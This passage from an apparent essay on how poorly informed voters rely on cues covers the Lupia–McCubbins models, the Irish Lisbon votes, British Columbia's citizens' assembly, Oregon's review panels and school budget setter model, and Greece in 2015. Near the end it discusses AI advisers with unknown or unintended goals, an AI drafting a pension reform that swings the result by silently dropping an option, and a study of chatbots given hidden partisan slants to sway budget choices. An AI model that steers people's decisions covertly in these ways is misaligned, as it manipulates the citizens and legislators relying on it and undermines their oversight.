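The case for cues rests partly on the lack of an alternative. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a presentation of work with Mathew McCubbins, who also co-wrote the Proposition 7 study, concludes that most legislators face hundreds or thousands of bills and rely on shortcuts for most of them. Anyone who thinks a vote based on cues is not a real decision would have to say the same of most votes in legislatures.

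### When a listener can learn from a speaker

Lupia and McCubbins tried to work out when a shortcut is a good one. In their model, a voter chooses between a proposal and the present law without knowing which is better for her. A speaker tells her the proposal is better or worse, and may lie. She is unsure whether the speaker knows the answer and whether the speaker wants what she wants.

If nothing outside the conversation restrains a speaker, he can persuade a listener only if she believes both that he knows something she does not and that their interests probably agree. She may follow him even if these beliefs are false, but if she knows too little to decide on her own, she chooses well only when both are true. The forged "voter manuals" of 1988 exploited this by misleading readers about whose interests the advice served.

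Outside forces can give a voter reason to trust a speaker whose interests are in doubt. The speaker may face a penalty for lying. Someone may check his statement, which gives the voter some chance of hearing the truth even if the speaker lies. Or he may have to spend money or effort to speak at all, which suggests that the outcome matters to him.

In laboratory experiments, Lupia and McCubbins had people predict coin tosses and paid them a dollar for each correct prediction. Another subject, the adviser, told them "heads" or "tails". In some trials the adviser earned money when the predictor was right, and in others when the predictor was wrong. Hidden die rolls could determine both what the adviser knew and whether the adviser gained from a right or a wrong prediction, so predictors had to judge the advice without knowing either. Some trials added a penalty for lying, a chance of verification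 or a charge for speaking. According to the model, advice should be persuasive and useful when a large enough penalty or a high enough chance of verification keeps the adviser honest. Burnett and colleagues report that the experiments supported the theory.

Because a coin toss is not political, the two researchers also ran a telephone experiment with 1,464 people. They told some participants that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal television host, supported or opposed spending money on prisons, and then asked for the participants' own opinions. They also asked how much the host knew about the subject and how often the participant agreed with him. Lupia concludes that a speaker's influence comes from these perceptions of knowledge and agreement, and that shared ideology affects influence through them.

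Suppose that an endorser knows whether a measure would help or harm it, and says so honestly. With probability *s* it shares the voter's interests, and otherwise its interests are the reverse of hers. The voter has no other information. If she follows the endorsement, she votes correctly with probability *s*, or nine times in ten when *s* is 0.9. When *s* is 0.1, she does just as well by voting the opposite way. The insurers of 1988 were an endorser of this kind for a driver who wanted lower premiums. When *s* is 0.5, the endorsement doesn't help her, however expert the endorser is, because following it and reversing it are both right half the time.

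An endorser's expertise matters when *s* is not close to 0.5. Suppose the endorser is informed with probability *k* and otherwise picks a side at random. A voter who follows the endorser is then right with probability *ks* + (1 − *k*)/2. If *s* = 0.9 and the endorser is informed only half the time, the voter is right 70% of the time.

Voting against a known opponent works only as long as the opponent states its real position. Once insurers realise that people will vote against their recommendations, they gain by recommending what they oppose. The South Los Angeles leaflet was an attempt at something similar. For this reason, in Lupia and McCubbins's basic model, a voter can learn from talk alone only if she thinks the speaker more likely than not shares her interests. The insurers' true position remained visible in 1988 largely because they spent so much money on it. An industry that runs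 a $60 million campaign, much of it against Proposition 103, cannot easily convince voters that it wants the measure to pass.

### An AI system as the adviser

The conditions are harder to meet when the advice comes from an AI system. Voters could guess what the insurers wanted because insurers sell insurance. The system behind the pension bill has no such business interest, and outsiders cannot readily tell which outcomes its advice favours. That depends on both the ministry's instructions and the developer's training, which may have produced goals that nobody intended. Suppose a voter thinks that *s* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. She will then be right half the time whether she follows the advice or does the opposite. If she knew the adviser was hostile, with *s* at 0.1, she could do the opposite and be right 90% of the time.

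That is probably too pessimistic about most systems. Developers try to build products that serve their users, and a ministry usually wants its pension fund to survive, so a voter may reasonably put *s* well above one half. But her estimate also has to be correct, and a persuasive system could raise it without changing *s*.

Verification would help even if she knew nothing about the system's interests. If the truth comes out before the vote with probability *v*, and she follows the advice otherwise, she is right with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*s*. If *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, she has a 70% chance of being right. For the pension bill, *v* is high on who pays more in the first year, but it may be close to zero on whether the fund will stay solvent.

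Penalties and costs are not much help either. A government could fine the developer or cancel its contract over a bad forecast, which might make the company more careful, but the evidence could take twenty years to arrive. Whether a penalty aimed at the system itself would change its advice depends on its goals, which the voter does not know. AI systems can write several thousand pages of analysis for so little money that the length does not show that anyone was willing to pay to be heard.

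Voters could turn to human endorsers instead, such as unions, employers or a mini-public. This worked in 1988 because the insurers knew what a 20% rate cut would do to their income. Similarly, a union that cannot follow the pension modelling still knows what a higher retirement age would do to its members, so voters can learn from its endorsement who would be worse off. But the union can only guess whether the plan will work, or repeat what somebody else said, so *k* is low. Lupia's test would also be impossible to apply, because he judged poorly informed voters by how closely they matched well-informed ones, and there is no well-informed group when nobody understands the analysis.

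The value of asking several AI systems depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose three systems each give the right recommendation 80% of the time, and all three recommend the bill. If their errors are independent, and the bill was as likely to be good as bad beforehand, the chance that they are right is above 98%. If they learned from much the same data and share all their errors, the chance is still 80%, the same as with one system. Likewise, if the ministry, the opposition and the unions all consult the same model about the bill, their three endorsements may amount to a single opinion.

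The endorsers of 1988 had separate advisers and good reasons to expose one another. Nader, for instance, telegraphed California's secretary of state to request a public warning that the "Democratic" voter manual came from the insurance industry. A parliament that wants equally useful endorsements of an AI-written bill would need AI systems from different developers, trained as differently as possible, and should let the bill's opponents instruct at least one of them.

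## Treaty and electoral reform votes in Ireland and British Columbia

Ireland rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and approved it in October 2009. In British Columbia, a province of Canada, a majority voted for a new way of electing the legislature in May 2005, but a clear majority voted against it in May 2009. Few people in either place knew much about what they were voting on.

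Californians in 1988 could learn something from the disagreement between insurers and consumer groups. In Ireland, nearly all the large parties took the same side, and in British Columbia neither main party took a position. Voters in British Columbia instead got advice from 160 citizens whom the province had picked by lottery, most of them unknown to the public.

### The Lisbon Treaty

EU member governments negotiated the Lisbon Treaty, which changed how the EU's institutions work, and Irish voters could only accept or reject it. Ireland held a referendum because its supreme court ruled in 1987 that constitutional changes affecting the country's sovereignty need voters' approval. Elkink, Quinlan and Sinnott (2011), in *Voting behaviour in the 2009 Irish referendum on the Lisbon Treaty*, point out that party endorsements are a weak cue in Irish votes on Europe, because parties that normally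 oppose each other all recommend a Yes.

On 12 June 2008, 53.4% voted No. In two surveys after the vote, lack of knowledge was the most common reason No voters gave. The figure was 42% in a survey by the polling company Millward Brown IMS (2008) and 22% in Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008).

Much of the gap comes from what the percentages measure. Millward Brown IMS reported the share of No voters who gave this reason, 42%, while Eurobarometer reported its share of all the reasons given, and many people gave more than one. Eurobarometer's summary describes its figure as a quarter of No voters, but they gave about one and a half reasons each, which suggests a share nearer a third. The categories also differed, as Eurobarometer's covered people who did not know enough about the treaty and would not vote for something unfamiliar, while Millward Brown IMS grouped together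 any lack of knowledge, information or understanding. Timing may also have contributed, because Eurobarometer's interviews began the day after the vote and those of Millward Brown IMS began six weeks later, when people had had time to hear others explain the result.

The European Commission's office in Ireland requested one survey and the Irish foreign ministry paid for the other. Both wanted the treaty, and were more comfortable hearing that voters had been uninformed than that they had disagreed. But voters cited their lack of information without prompting, and non-voters gave similar answers. When Eurobarometer gave non-voters a list of possible reasons for not voting, 52% agreed that they had not fully understood the issues.

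Some voters instead held false beliefs about the treaty. Millward Brown IMS asked whether it would introduce conscription into a European army. Only 37% correctly said it would not, while 33% said it would and 30% did not know, as Collins reported in *Failure to inform voters doomed Lisbon*. About a third also thought Ireland would lose control of its abortion policy. People who voted No were far more likely than Yes voters to hold such beliefs, although some may have accepted the rumours because they already disliked the treaty. Anyone with the text and some legal training could have shown that the treaty contained no conscription, so this failure is much easier to repair than the one in the pension case.

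In June 2009 the other member states gave Ireland legal guarantees that the treaty did not affect its laws on abortion, neutrality or taxation. They also agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission. The No side had often complained that Ireland would lose its own. The text of the treaty stayed the same, because any real change would have required the countries that had already ratified it to approve it again. Irish voters approved the treaty on 2 October 2009.

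### What changed in Ireland

By the second vote, Ireland was in a severe recession. Unemployment had risen from 5.5% to 12.9% within a year, and the government, which was asking for a Yes, was more unpopular than ever. If voters had used the referendum mainly to punish the government, the treaty should have failed again.

Elkink and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,002 people from November 2009. Dissatisfaction with the government pushed people towards No, but attitudes to Europe mattered more. People tended to vote Yes if they thought EU membership was a good thing or expected the treaty to help Ireland's economy, and No if they thought unification had gone too far. Personal financial difficulty made no clear difference, which counts against the popular theory that voters approved the treaty out of panic.

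In 2008, people who knew less were more likely to vote No, even when researchers compared people with similar attitudes to Europe. Elkink and colleagues no longer found this direct effect in 2009, though knowledge still affected people's votes by influencing their view of the EU.

This does not show that voters had learned what the treaty contained. The survey repeated the question about its contents, but the guarantees had made the question ambiguous. Some people answered about the treaty and others about the guarantees, so the researchers could not use the replies. The finding about the economy also has a weakness, because interviewers asked several weeks after the vote whether the Yes result had improved Ireland's prospects, and people who had voted Yes had an obvious motive to say that it had.

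### The British Columbia assembly

The government of British Columbia set up its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform in 2004. The assembly had 160 members, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. The organisers selected a man and a woman from each electoral district by a nearly random process and excluded politicians and party professionals. Over ten months, members learned about electoral systems from experts, held public hearings, and then deliberated. More than 90% of them backed the resulting recommendation that the province adopt the single transferable vote (STV).

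Under STV, each district elects several members, and voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat. With 100,000 votes and four seats, the quota is 20,001, the smallest number that no more than four candidates can reach. If one candidate gets 25,000 first preferences, she has 4,999 more than she needs. In a typical version of the system, all 25,000 ballots then pass to the voters' next choices, each now worth about a fifth of a vote. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out, and those ballots also pass to the voters' next choices. Ranking candidates is easy, but few people could follow the count, and fewer could predict how it would affect the province's politics. They could look for evidence in Ireland, though, which elects its parliament by STV.

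The government had chosen the subject. Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real*, argues that citizens' actual power in such a body depends partly on the institutional constraints around it. But within its subject, the assembly wrote the proposal that went to the voters. This made it an agenda setter, which is rare for a mini-public. A No result would have kept the existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat.

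In British Columbia's May 2005 referendum, 57.7% voted for the single transferable vote (STV), which a citizens' assembly had recommended, but the law required 60%. Most voters knew little about STV. *Deliberation, information, and trust* (2009), by Cutler, Johnston and colleagues, examines why so many supported it anyway. About three fifths of voters belonged to a group it calls "distrustful populists", who cared whether the assembly's members were like themselves and had the public interest in mind. Those who thought so were more likely to vote Yes. A better-educated group cared about this and about whether the members had become competent to judge. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to trust it and to vote Yes.

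Like Lupia's exit poll, these surveys measured what voters knew but did not experimentally vary it. People who were already keen on electoral reform may have paid more attention to the assembly, so part of the link may exist because support led to knowledge.

### Why the same proposal lost in 2009

Four years later only 39% voted for STV. According to *What killed BC-STV* (Carty, Cutler and Fournier, 2009), an article for the news site The Tyee based on surveys from both years, voters had not discovered its flaws in the meantime. They knew only slightly more about it, answering an average of 2.5 out of six questions correctly, and more than a third admitted knowing nothing about it.

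By 2009 the assembly, whose members had finished their work in 2004, had almost no influence on votes, and people decided mainly by what they thought of STV itself. Support for STV had also become more divided by party. Supporters of the governing Liberals had split evenly in 2005, but in 2009 only one in five of them voted for STV, and they had become fonder of an electoral system that gave their party strong majorities. Support fell from 63% to 43% among voters who were undecided between the parties, but by less than five points among supporters of the New Democrats and the Greens.

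Finally, the ballot wording changed. In 2005 it asked whether the province should change to the system "recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", and did not mention the existing one. In 2009 it offered a choice between the existing system and one "proposed" by the assembly. Carty and colleagues think this accounts for some of the remaining fall, but they call it a supposition.

By 2009, awareness of the assembly had faded among all groups of voters, but support for STV collapsed only among Liberals and undecided voters. If the assembly's recommendation had been sustaining the Yes vote across the province, support should have fallen among Greens too. The surveys are consistent with two explanations. The recommendation may have mattered most to Liberals, whose party interest favored a No vote, while New Democrats and Greens had their own reasons to want STV. Or Liberals may have realized by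 2009 what they stood to lose.

### Four kinds of political trust

In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship*, Warren and Gastil (2015) use the British Columbia case to support a general theory. No citizen has time to study more than a few public decisions, so everyone must leave most of them to others. To trust someone sensibly on a subject, a citizen must judge that that person is competent and has her interests in view, much as in Lupia and McCubbins's model. Warren and Gastil distinguish four kinds of trust by how hard this judgment is and how much existing institutions help with it.

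| Whom citizens trust | Example | How hard it is to judge | What helps them judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and professionals | Geologists on earthquake safety | Fairly easy | Qualifications, professional discipline |
| Public institutions | Courts, auditors, electoral commissions | Moderately hard | Rules on conflicts of interest, transparency, outside audits |
| Political representatives | A legislator who shares the voter's values | Hard | Elections, public debate |
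| Sources that help citizens decide for themselves | A panel that studies a ballot measure | Hard | Little or nothing |

Warren and Gastil call the last kind "facilitative trust", and they think mini-publics could supply it. Politicians and lobbyists usually know a subject well, but use their knowledge to defend a position they already hold. Citizens with no strong position seldom know much. A lottery selects mostly such citizens, and the panel then teaches them. Warren and Gastil concede that the lottery also tends to leave out the people keenest to learn, so the panel's success depends heavily on how well it teaches.

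In their view, people who rely on such a panel still use their own judgment, because they have to decide whom to trust and can do that well or badly. Trusting the panel also frees their attention for matters where trust would be unwise. British Columbians who wanted to check on the assembly could attend its meetings and read its materials online. For everyone else, the members' ten months of weekend meetings were some evidence that they had taken the work seriously.

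This argument is a good defence of a voter who has looked into the panel a little. It may not cover someone who has heard only that the members were ordinary people, because she has learned about their interests but nothing about their competence. Most British Columbians who trusted the assembly seem to have been closer to this second voter.

### Oregon's review panels

Oregon has tried a version in which citizens have much less power than the British Columbia assembly had, because they review a ballot measure but do not write it. Under the Citizens' Initiative Review, which the legislature created in 2009, about two dozen voters chosen by near-random selection spend up to five days on a single measure. They question both campaigns and, in most years, neutral experts. Then they write one page of key facts and arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every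 registered household.

In 2010 one panel studied a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences that had close to 70% support. By the end of the week the panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3. In an online experiment, about two thirds of people who saw only official information or none favoured the measure, compared with 40% of those who read the panel's page. Warren and Gastil mention that readers also became less certain of how to vote and more inclined to look for more information. The experiment put the page in front of these readers, but in the real election only 40% of voters had heard of the review, a share that rose to 54% by 2014.

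If such panels work as trusted proxies, people who trust them should respond more to what they write. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, tested this with panels in three states in 2018. Only a quarter of respondents would trust a mini-public to make decisions for the wider public, and 39% would not. Yet in Oregon, people who read only the official pamphlet favoured a bond for affordable housing by 54% to 27%, while those who also read the page written by the panel opposed it by 49% to 36%. In California, the panel's page narrowed a gap on rent control, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Massachusetts, it did not change voting intentions on hospital staffing but made people better informed.

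Már and Gastil found that people with little trust in mini-publics showed these effects about as strongly as people with a lot. Telling Californians that a panel had been randomly selected, or had heard independent experts, did not raise their trust, and mentioning that it had heard advocates from both sides slightly lowered their trust.

One explanation is that readers used the page as information. It showed them facts and arguments but not how the panellists had voted, and a reader can weigh an argument about rent control without caring who wrote it. If so, the panels are useful because they condense material that voters lack the time to study into something short enough to judge directly, which is a different reason from the one Warren and Gastil gave.

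The test was not strong, however. Only 137 people took part in the relevant Oregon comparison, too few to detect a moderate difference between trusting and distrustful readers. Már and Gastil also asked about trust in mini-publics in general, not in the panel whose page people read. In a much larger analysis, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) concluded that the review's impact did depend partly on trust in citizen deliberation. In Switzerland, 20 citizens wrote a similar page about a housing initiative. Geisler (2022), in *Public trust in citizens’ juries when the people decide on policies*, found that trust in the panel was the main influence on how useful readers thought the page was. People who find a page useful may not vote differently because of it, but it would be odd if trust played no part.

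There is stronger evidence that the pages inform people. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 panels, with 10,872 respondents in total. Readers' factual beliefs became more accurate in every group studied. The gains were somewhat smaller among Asian, Black and Hispanic readers than among white readers, and differences in trust did not explain the gap.

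Oregon has not given the review secure support. A 2013 document from the Oregon Legislature shows that it depended on gifts and grants, with no money from the state's general fund and no permanent staff. No citizens' initiative qualified for the state's 2026 ballot, which had not happened since 1966 (News From The States, 2026), so the review would have had none to evaluate that year.

### What a panel has to be able to learn

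All these panels studied subjects that an ordinary person can learn. STV is complicated, but a patient teacher can explain it over a few weekends, and rent control takes less time. The panels solved the problem of time by having a few people study the subject on everyone's behalf, and they partly solved the lack of training.

A panel on the pension bill could do part of this, such as finding out who would pay more, and AI tools might help it read the documents faster. It could not explain why the nine changes work together, since even the actuaries cannot. After ten months, its members would still be ordinary people concerned with the public interest, but they would know no more about this central point than the voters relying on them.

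Voters might well trust a panel that could not judge whether a plan would work. Most people in British Columbia asked only whether the panel's members were like themselves, and if most voters did the same here, the answer would still be yes. An honest panel would have to state this limitation at the top of its page.

### "If you don't know, vote no"

Many Irish voters in 2008 seem to have followed the rule that someone who does not understand a proposal should reject it. There are good arguments for this rule. People have lived with the present law and know roughly how it affects them, while the proposal comes from somebody who wants it passed. Governments that expect voters to follow the rule also have a reason to explain their proposals. A No vote is often easier to reverse, too. Ireland rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, but after approving it, Ireland could not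 have withdrawn from it on its own without leaving the EU.

A voter who doesn't know what a proposal contains may still have some idea whether it is good. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that it is better than the fallback, and that she gains *G* if it is better and loses *L* if it is worse. She should vote Yes when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible loss is four times the possible gain, she needs to be more than 80% confident, and ignorance is a fair reason to vote No. If the two are equal, she needs to be only more than 50% confident, and an endorsement from people she trusts could be enough. If the pension fund stops paying in January unless the bill passes, *G* may be nine times *L*, and she would need to be only just over 10% confident.

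The rule also means that opponents of a measure don't have to show it is bad if they can leave voters unsure what is in it, which is easy to do with a rumour about conscription. The Yes side gains much less from confusion. In Eurobarometer's survey, 68% of those who voted, including most Yes voters, thought the No campaign was more convincing.

Voters who don't understand a proposal can also abstain, but that leaves the choice to better-informed voters, who may want different things. According to Millward Brown IMS, 63% of skilled manual workers and 65% of the lowest social group voted No to Lisbon, while in Eurobarometer's survey most of the self-employed and the highly educated voted Yes. If poorer voters had abstained because they felt less sure they understood the treaty, the people with most to gain from European integration would have decided for them.

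The best argument for the rule is much weaker when a bill rests on opaque analysis. The ministry cannot respond to a No by explaining the plan better, because nobody can explain it. It can only offer a simpler plan that people can follow, which will probably do less to rescue the fund. Voters might reasonably accept a less effective plan in order to know what they are agreeing to, provided the fund can survive under it.

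### Asking twice

Supporters of Ireland's second vote could argue that it corrected a mistake. A third of the public had wrongly believed that the treaty contained a conscription clause, and many No voters had said they lacked information. The government found out what people objected to, obtained guarantees on several of those points, and held a second vote in which people could still vote No. Many No voters had wanted something like this, since at least three quarters of No voters told Eurobarometer that the result would put Ireland in a strong position to renegotiate.

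One objection to repeat referendums is that governments hold them only when they dislike the first result. Elkink and colleagues describe a pattern in which larger powers press small member states to vote again until they get the result they want, offering concessions that tend to be marginal. Ireland had already voted twice on the Nice Treaty, rejecting it in 2001 and approving it in 2002. If Irish voters had approved the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 while believing something false in its favour, probably nobody would have arranged another vote to correct the mistake.

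Repeating a vote after a No but not after a Yes favours the proposal even if voters never tire of voting. If short-lived moods and events give a proposal a 40% chance in any one vote, its chance of passing rises to 64% when the government can hold up to two votes and 78% when it can hold up to three.

The Irish evidence does not settle which description fits. If the second vote corrected an error, false beliefs about the treaty should have become less common between the two votes, but the guarantees had spoiled the question that might have shown this. Votes in 2009 followed people's attitudes to Europe, which suggests that voters were expressing a real preference and not just giving in. But 63% of No voters had already thought well of the EU in 2008, so many of them may have changed their vote without changing their view of Europe. The recession had also changed the consequences that people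 expected from a No vote.

The case for a second vote was clearer after the first Nice referendum, in which only 35% of the electorate took part. Millward Brown IMS attributes the different result in the second vote mainly to Yes voters who had stayed at home the first time. Repeating the vote brought more people into the decision, which is easier to defend than asking the same people to reconsider.

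British Columbia shows that holding a second vote does not reliably produce a Yes. STV had won a majority in 2005 and failed only because of the 60% threshold, so its supporters had a strong claim to another vote, but they lost it badly. Nothing had happened in the meantime to teach voters more about the system, and most of them had forgotten the people who had studied it for them. A second vote is easier to justify if someone has since answered the objections to the first proposal, and if opponents could also get a second vote after a Yes. British Columbia could have met the latter condition, because a later legislature could have restored the old electoral system, although all its members would have been elected under the new one.

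## Oregon's school budget votes and the power to write the options

Irish voters voted twice on the Lisbon Treaty, but in the 1970s an Oregon school board could put the same year's budget to its voters up to eight times when state law allowed it. The board and its superintendent wrote each proposal, and voters could only accept or reject it.

A patient resident could follow a school budget, and voters got another chance the next year. Oregon is still useful here because the fallback varied greatly between districts, for reasons that had little to do with what their schools needed. That variation let researchers measure how much power a bad fallback gives to whoever writes the proposal.

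### A fallback that dated from 1916

Each district could levy a certain amount of property tax without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explain in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* that this amount started from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. In slightly simplified form, the levy allowed in year *t* was base × 1.06^(*t* − 1916). By 1971 a base of $10,000 had grown to about $246,500. But many districts had a very low base or none at all, and without a base the allowed levy stayed at zero.

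A school board that wanted to spend more than the fallback amount needed a majority in a referendum. If it lost every vote, the district had only that amount and state aid. In many districts, this was too little to run the schools.

### Why a worse fallback produces a bigger budget

Romer and Rosenthal asked what a board would propose if it wanted as much money as voters would approve. Take the median voter, who wants a budget of *m*. Half the electorate wants at least that much, and half wants at most that much. Assume that her preferences are symmetric, so that ten too much is as bad for her as ten too little. If the proposal fails, the schools get the fallback *q*, which is lower than *m*. She will accept a proposal *x* as long as it is no further from *m* than *q* is:

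|*x* − *m*| ≤ *m* − *q*

The largest *x* that meets this condition is *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*, and that is what the board proposes.

If the median voter's preferred budget *m* is 100 and the fallback *q* is 40, the board can get 160. If *q* is 90, it can get only 110. Each dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to the approved budget. The proposal of 160 passes because 100 is the midpoint between 40 and 160, so everyone who wants 100 or more is at least as close to 160 as to 40. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters say Yes.) The median voter is 60 away from the budget she wants at either 160 or 40, so the board captures the whole benefit of the deal.

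A board need not be greedy to act this way. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a superintendent may sincerely believe the community needs better schools than it is willing to pay for. They assume that everyone votes and that the board knows what voters want, and neither assumption is fully realistic. Symmetry is also a simplification, because a parent who thinks closed schools are far worse than high taxes would accept even more than 160.

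The model implies, oddly, that voters can be better off when the board may raise some tax without asking them. If every dollar needs their approval, the fallback is zero, and the board can get 200, twice what the median voter wants. If the board may levy 90 without a vote, the most it can win in a referendum is 110. The advantage disappears if the amount the board can levy without a vote is far above what voters want, because they then have no way to bring it down.

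Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill before the US Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency that did essential work might use the deadline to ask for more money. A pension law that lapses after five years carries the same risk. Members can refuse to renew it if the old law then comes back into force. But if payments would stop, the ministry can use that threat to press members to accept its proposal, even though the clause was meant to give them control.

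### What boards and voters did

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested the model on 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil. They estimated that schools could not stay open on less than about $211 per pupil. Boards whose fallback seemed to voters to be just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3% higher than boards whose fallback seemed just above it, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

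Voters were also wrong about the fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil whatever the result, but people voted almost as if this money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues calculate that boards could therefore add the aid to their budgets without lowering local taxes, which raised spending by about 30%. Voters' ignorance of the aid also made a No vote look more dangerous than it was, because with the aid included, nearly every district would have been above the budget level at which schools close.

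Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 and found instead that large districts used almost every dollar of the aid to replace local tax. But they too found that large districts relied on low fallbacks, and the implied threat of closure, to get more spending than voters wanted.

When voters rejected a budget, boards seldom cut it by much. In the 1971 data, 69 of the 111 districts passed their first proposal. Of the 42 that had to ask again, 16 proposed the same budget, three proposed a slightly larger one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more people vote as closure comes nearer, especially those with most to lose. They cite a Michigan district where an unchanged budget passed the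 second time because more women with school-age children voted. Ireland at least obtained guarantees before asking its voters again, whereas most of these boards offered little or nothing new and relied on the fallback to win approval.

A setter can also change who votes. *When Voters Make Laws* (Garrett and McCubbins, 2008) describes a hospital district near San Diego that twice failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed to borrow money for building work, getting about 65% on the second attempt. The district then considered redrawing its boundaries to take in residents more likely to vote yes.

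### A kinder fallback

Oregon schools closed nine times between 1976 and 1987 because residents had refused to fund them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. In May 1987, the state's voters approved a rule, known as the safety net, that let a district keep levying the last amount its voters had approved if they rejected a new levy. It passed by 56% to 44%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*.

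The change made a second test possible. Until 1987, a defeat could leave a district with little or nothing. From then until 1990, the district kept at least the previous year's budget in dollars. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that this safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. In the example, raising *q* from 40 to 90 lowered the largest budget a board could win from 160 to 110. The 1971 study compared districts and this one compared periods, so it is hard to attribute both results to some other cause.

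In the model, such a reform also doesn't let voters reverse earlier increases. If a board had already obtained 160 under the old threat, the new fallback is 160, and a median voter who wants 100 can stop the budget from rising but can't bring it down.

Voters often chose No once it was safer to do so. By late September 1987, 37 of Oregon's 304 districts, with about 15% of the state's pupils, were relying on the safety net, and critics had begun to call it a "safety noose". After voters in Hillsboro rejected a levy of $2.5 million, the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports, although one of its schools had the state's champion football team. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reports that the number of districts on the safety net had risen to 48 by May 1989. One of them, Josephine County, had no music, art or physical education teachers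 and had for a time stopped all its school buses.

Some of these voters may have wanted cheaper schools all along and could now say so. Others may have expected the board to come back with something better, as Irish No voters did in 2008. The threat of closure had hidden this disagreement, because people who thought the budget too high had voted for it anyway. A fallback fixed in dollars also buys less every year that prices rise, so that threat slowly returns. If a school's costs grow by 5% a year, a frozen budget buys about 14% less after three years.

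In 1989 the legislature offered voters a more permanent repair, which would have given new tax bases to the 100 districts that had none and let their levies grow by up to 6% a year without a vote. Statewide, 58.9% voted No, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. The measure resembled what the setter model recommends, but it would have let a district take any of its last three levies, plus 6%, as its new base. Where boards had won those levies by threatening closure, the measure would have made the inflated budgets permanent, so some of the No voters may have judged their interests well.

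### Greece in 2015

In 2015, the Greek government asked voters about the terms that the country's creditors had set for further loans. Unlike Oregon's voters, Greek voters could not look up what would happen if they rejected the proposal.

Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras announced the referendum on 27 June and held it on 5 July. The ballot asked about two documents, a list of reforms and a "Preliminary Debt Sustainability Analysis". Few people can have mastered either in eight days, and an error in the official Greek translation of the debt analysis made it harder. The English text found no sustainability problems under two scenarios, but the Greek version left out the word "no". Studying the documents would have been of limited use anyway, because the creditors had already withdrawn the offer.

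So both campaigns argued about what would follow a No vote. Tsipras said it would strengthen Greece's position in the negotiations. The European Commission said the real question was whether Greece would stay in the euro. No won with 61.3% of the vote, and on 13 July the government agreed to a bailout on harsher terms than those voters had rejected.

In the setter model everyone knows *q*, the outcome of a No vote, but Greek voters had to guess it, and the creditors, who had no vote, largely determined it. Understanding every line of the debt analysis would not have helped a voter predict the deal of 13 July. Members voting on the pension bill could be in a similar position if the fund depends on lenders who have not said what they will do after a No.

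### Leaving out one option

The Oregon boards controlled only the size of the proposed budget, whereas an AI system that prepares a pension reform chooses among different kinds of reform and can affect the result by leaving one out. Suppose a parliament of 100 members could save the pension fund in three ways, which its members rank as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
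|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Later retirement | Inheritance tax | Higher contributions |
| 35 | Higher contributions | Inheritance tax | Later retirement |
| 25 | Inheritance tax | Higher contributions | Later retirement |

If members compare the plans two at a time, the inheritance tax beats later retirement by 60 to 40 and higher contributions by 65 to 35. If the system drops every plan that taxes inheritances before anyone sees a draft, members choose between the other two, and higher contributions win by 60 to 40. Nobody has lied to them or pressured them, and they may understand both plans perfectly. But 65 of the 100 members would have preferred the plan they never saw, even though the result looks like a clear mandate.

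The form of the ballot also affects which plan wins. If the ballot listed all three plans and each member could vote for only one, later retirement would win with 40 votes, although 60 members rank it last.

With other rankings, whoever trims the list can choose the winner outright. Suppose the 40 members now prefer later retirement, then higher contributions, then the inheritance tax. The 35 prefer higher contributions, then the inheritance tax, then later retirement. The 25 prefer the inheritance tax, then later retirement, then higher contributions. Later retirement now beats higher contributions by 65 to 35, higher contributions beat the inheritance tax by 75 to 25, and the inheritance tax beats later retirement by 60 to 40. Each plan loses to one of the others, so a system that strikes out any one plan determines which of the remaining two wins.

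An AI system can do this without intending to. It may drop the inheritance tax because the ministry's instructions mentioned "politically realistic" plans, or because similar reforms in its training data rarely included such a tax.

### Advice that changes how people choose

An adviser can still influence people who have every option in front of them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to play a city mayor. Each could divide spare money however they liked between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed their budget to a chatbot, discussed it, and then settled on a final version. Hidden instructions gave some chatbots a liberal slant and others a conservative one, while the rest were neutral.

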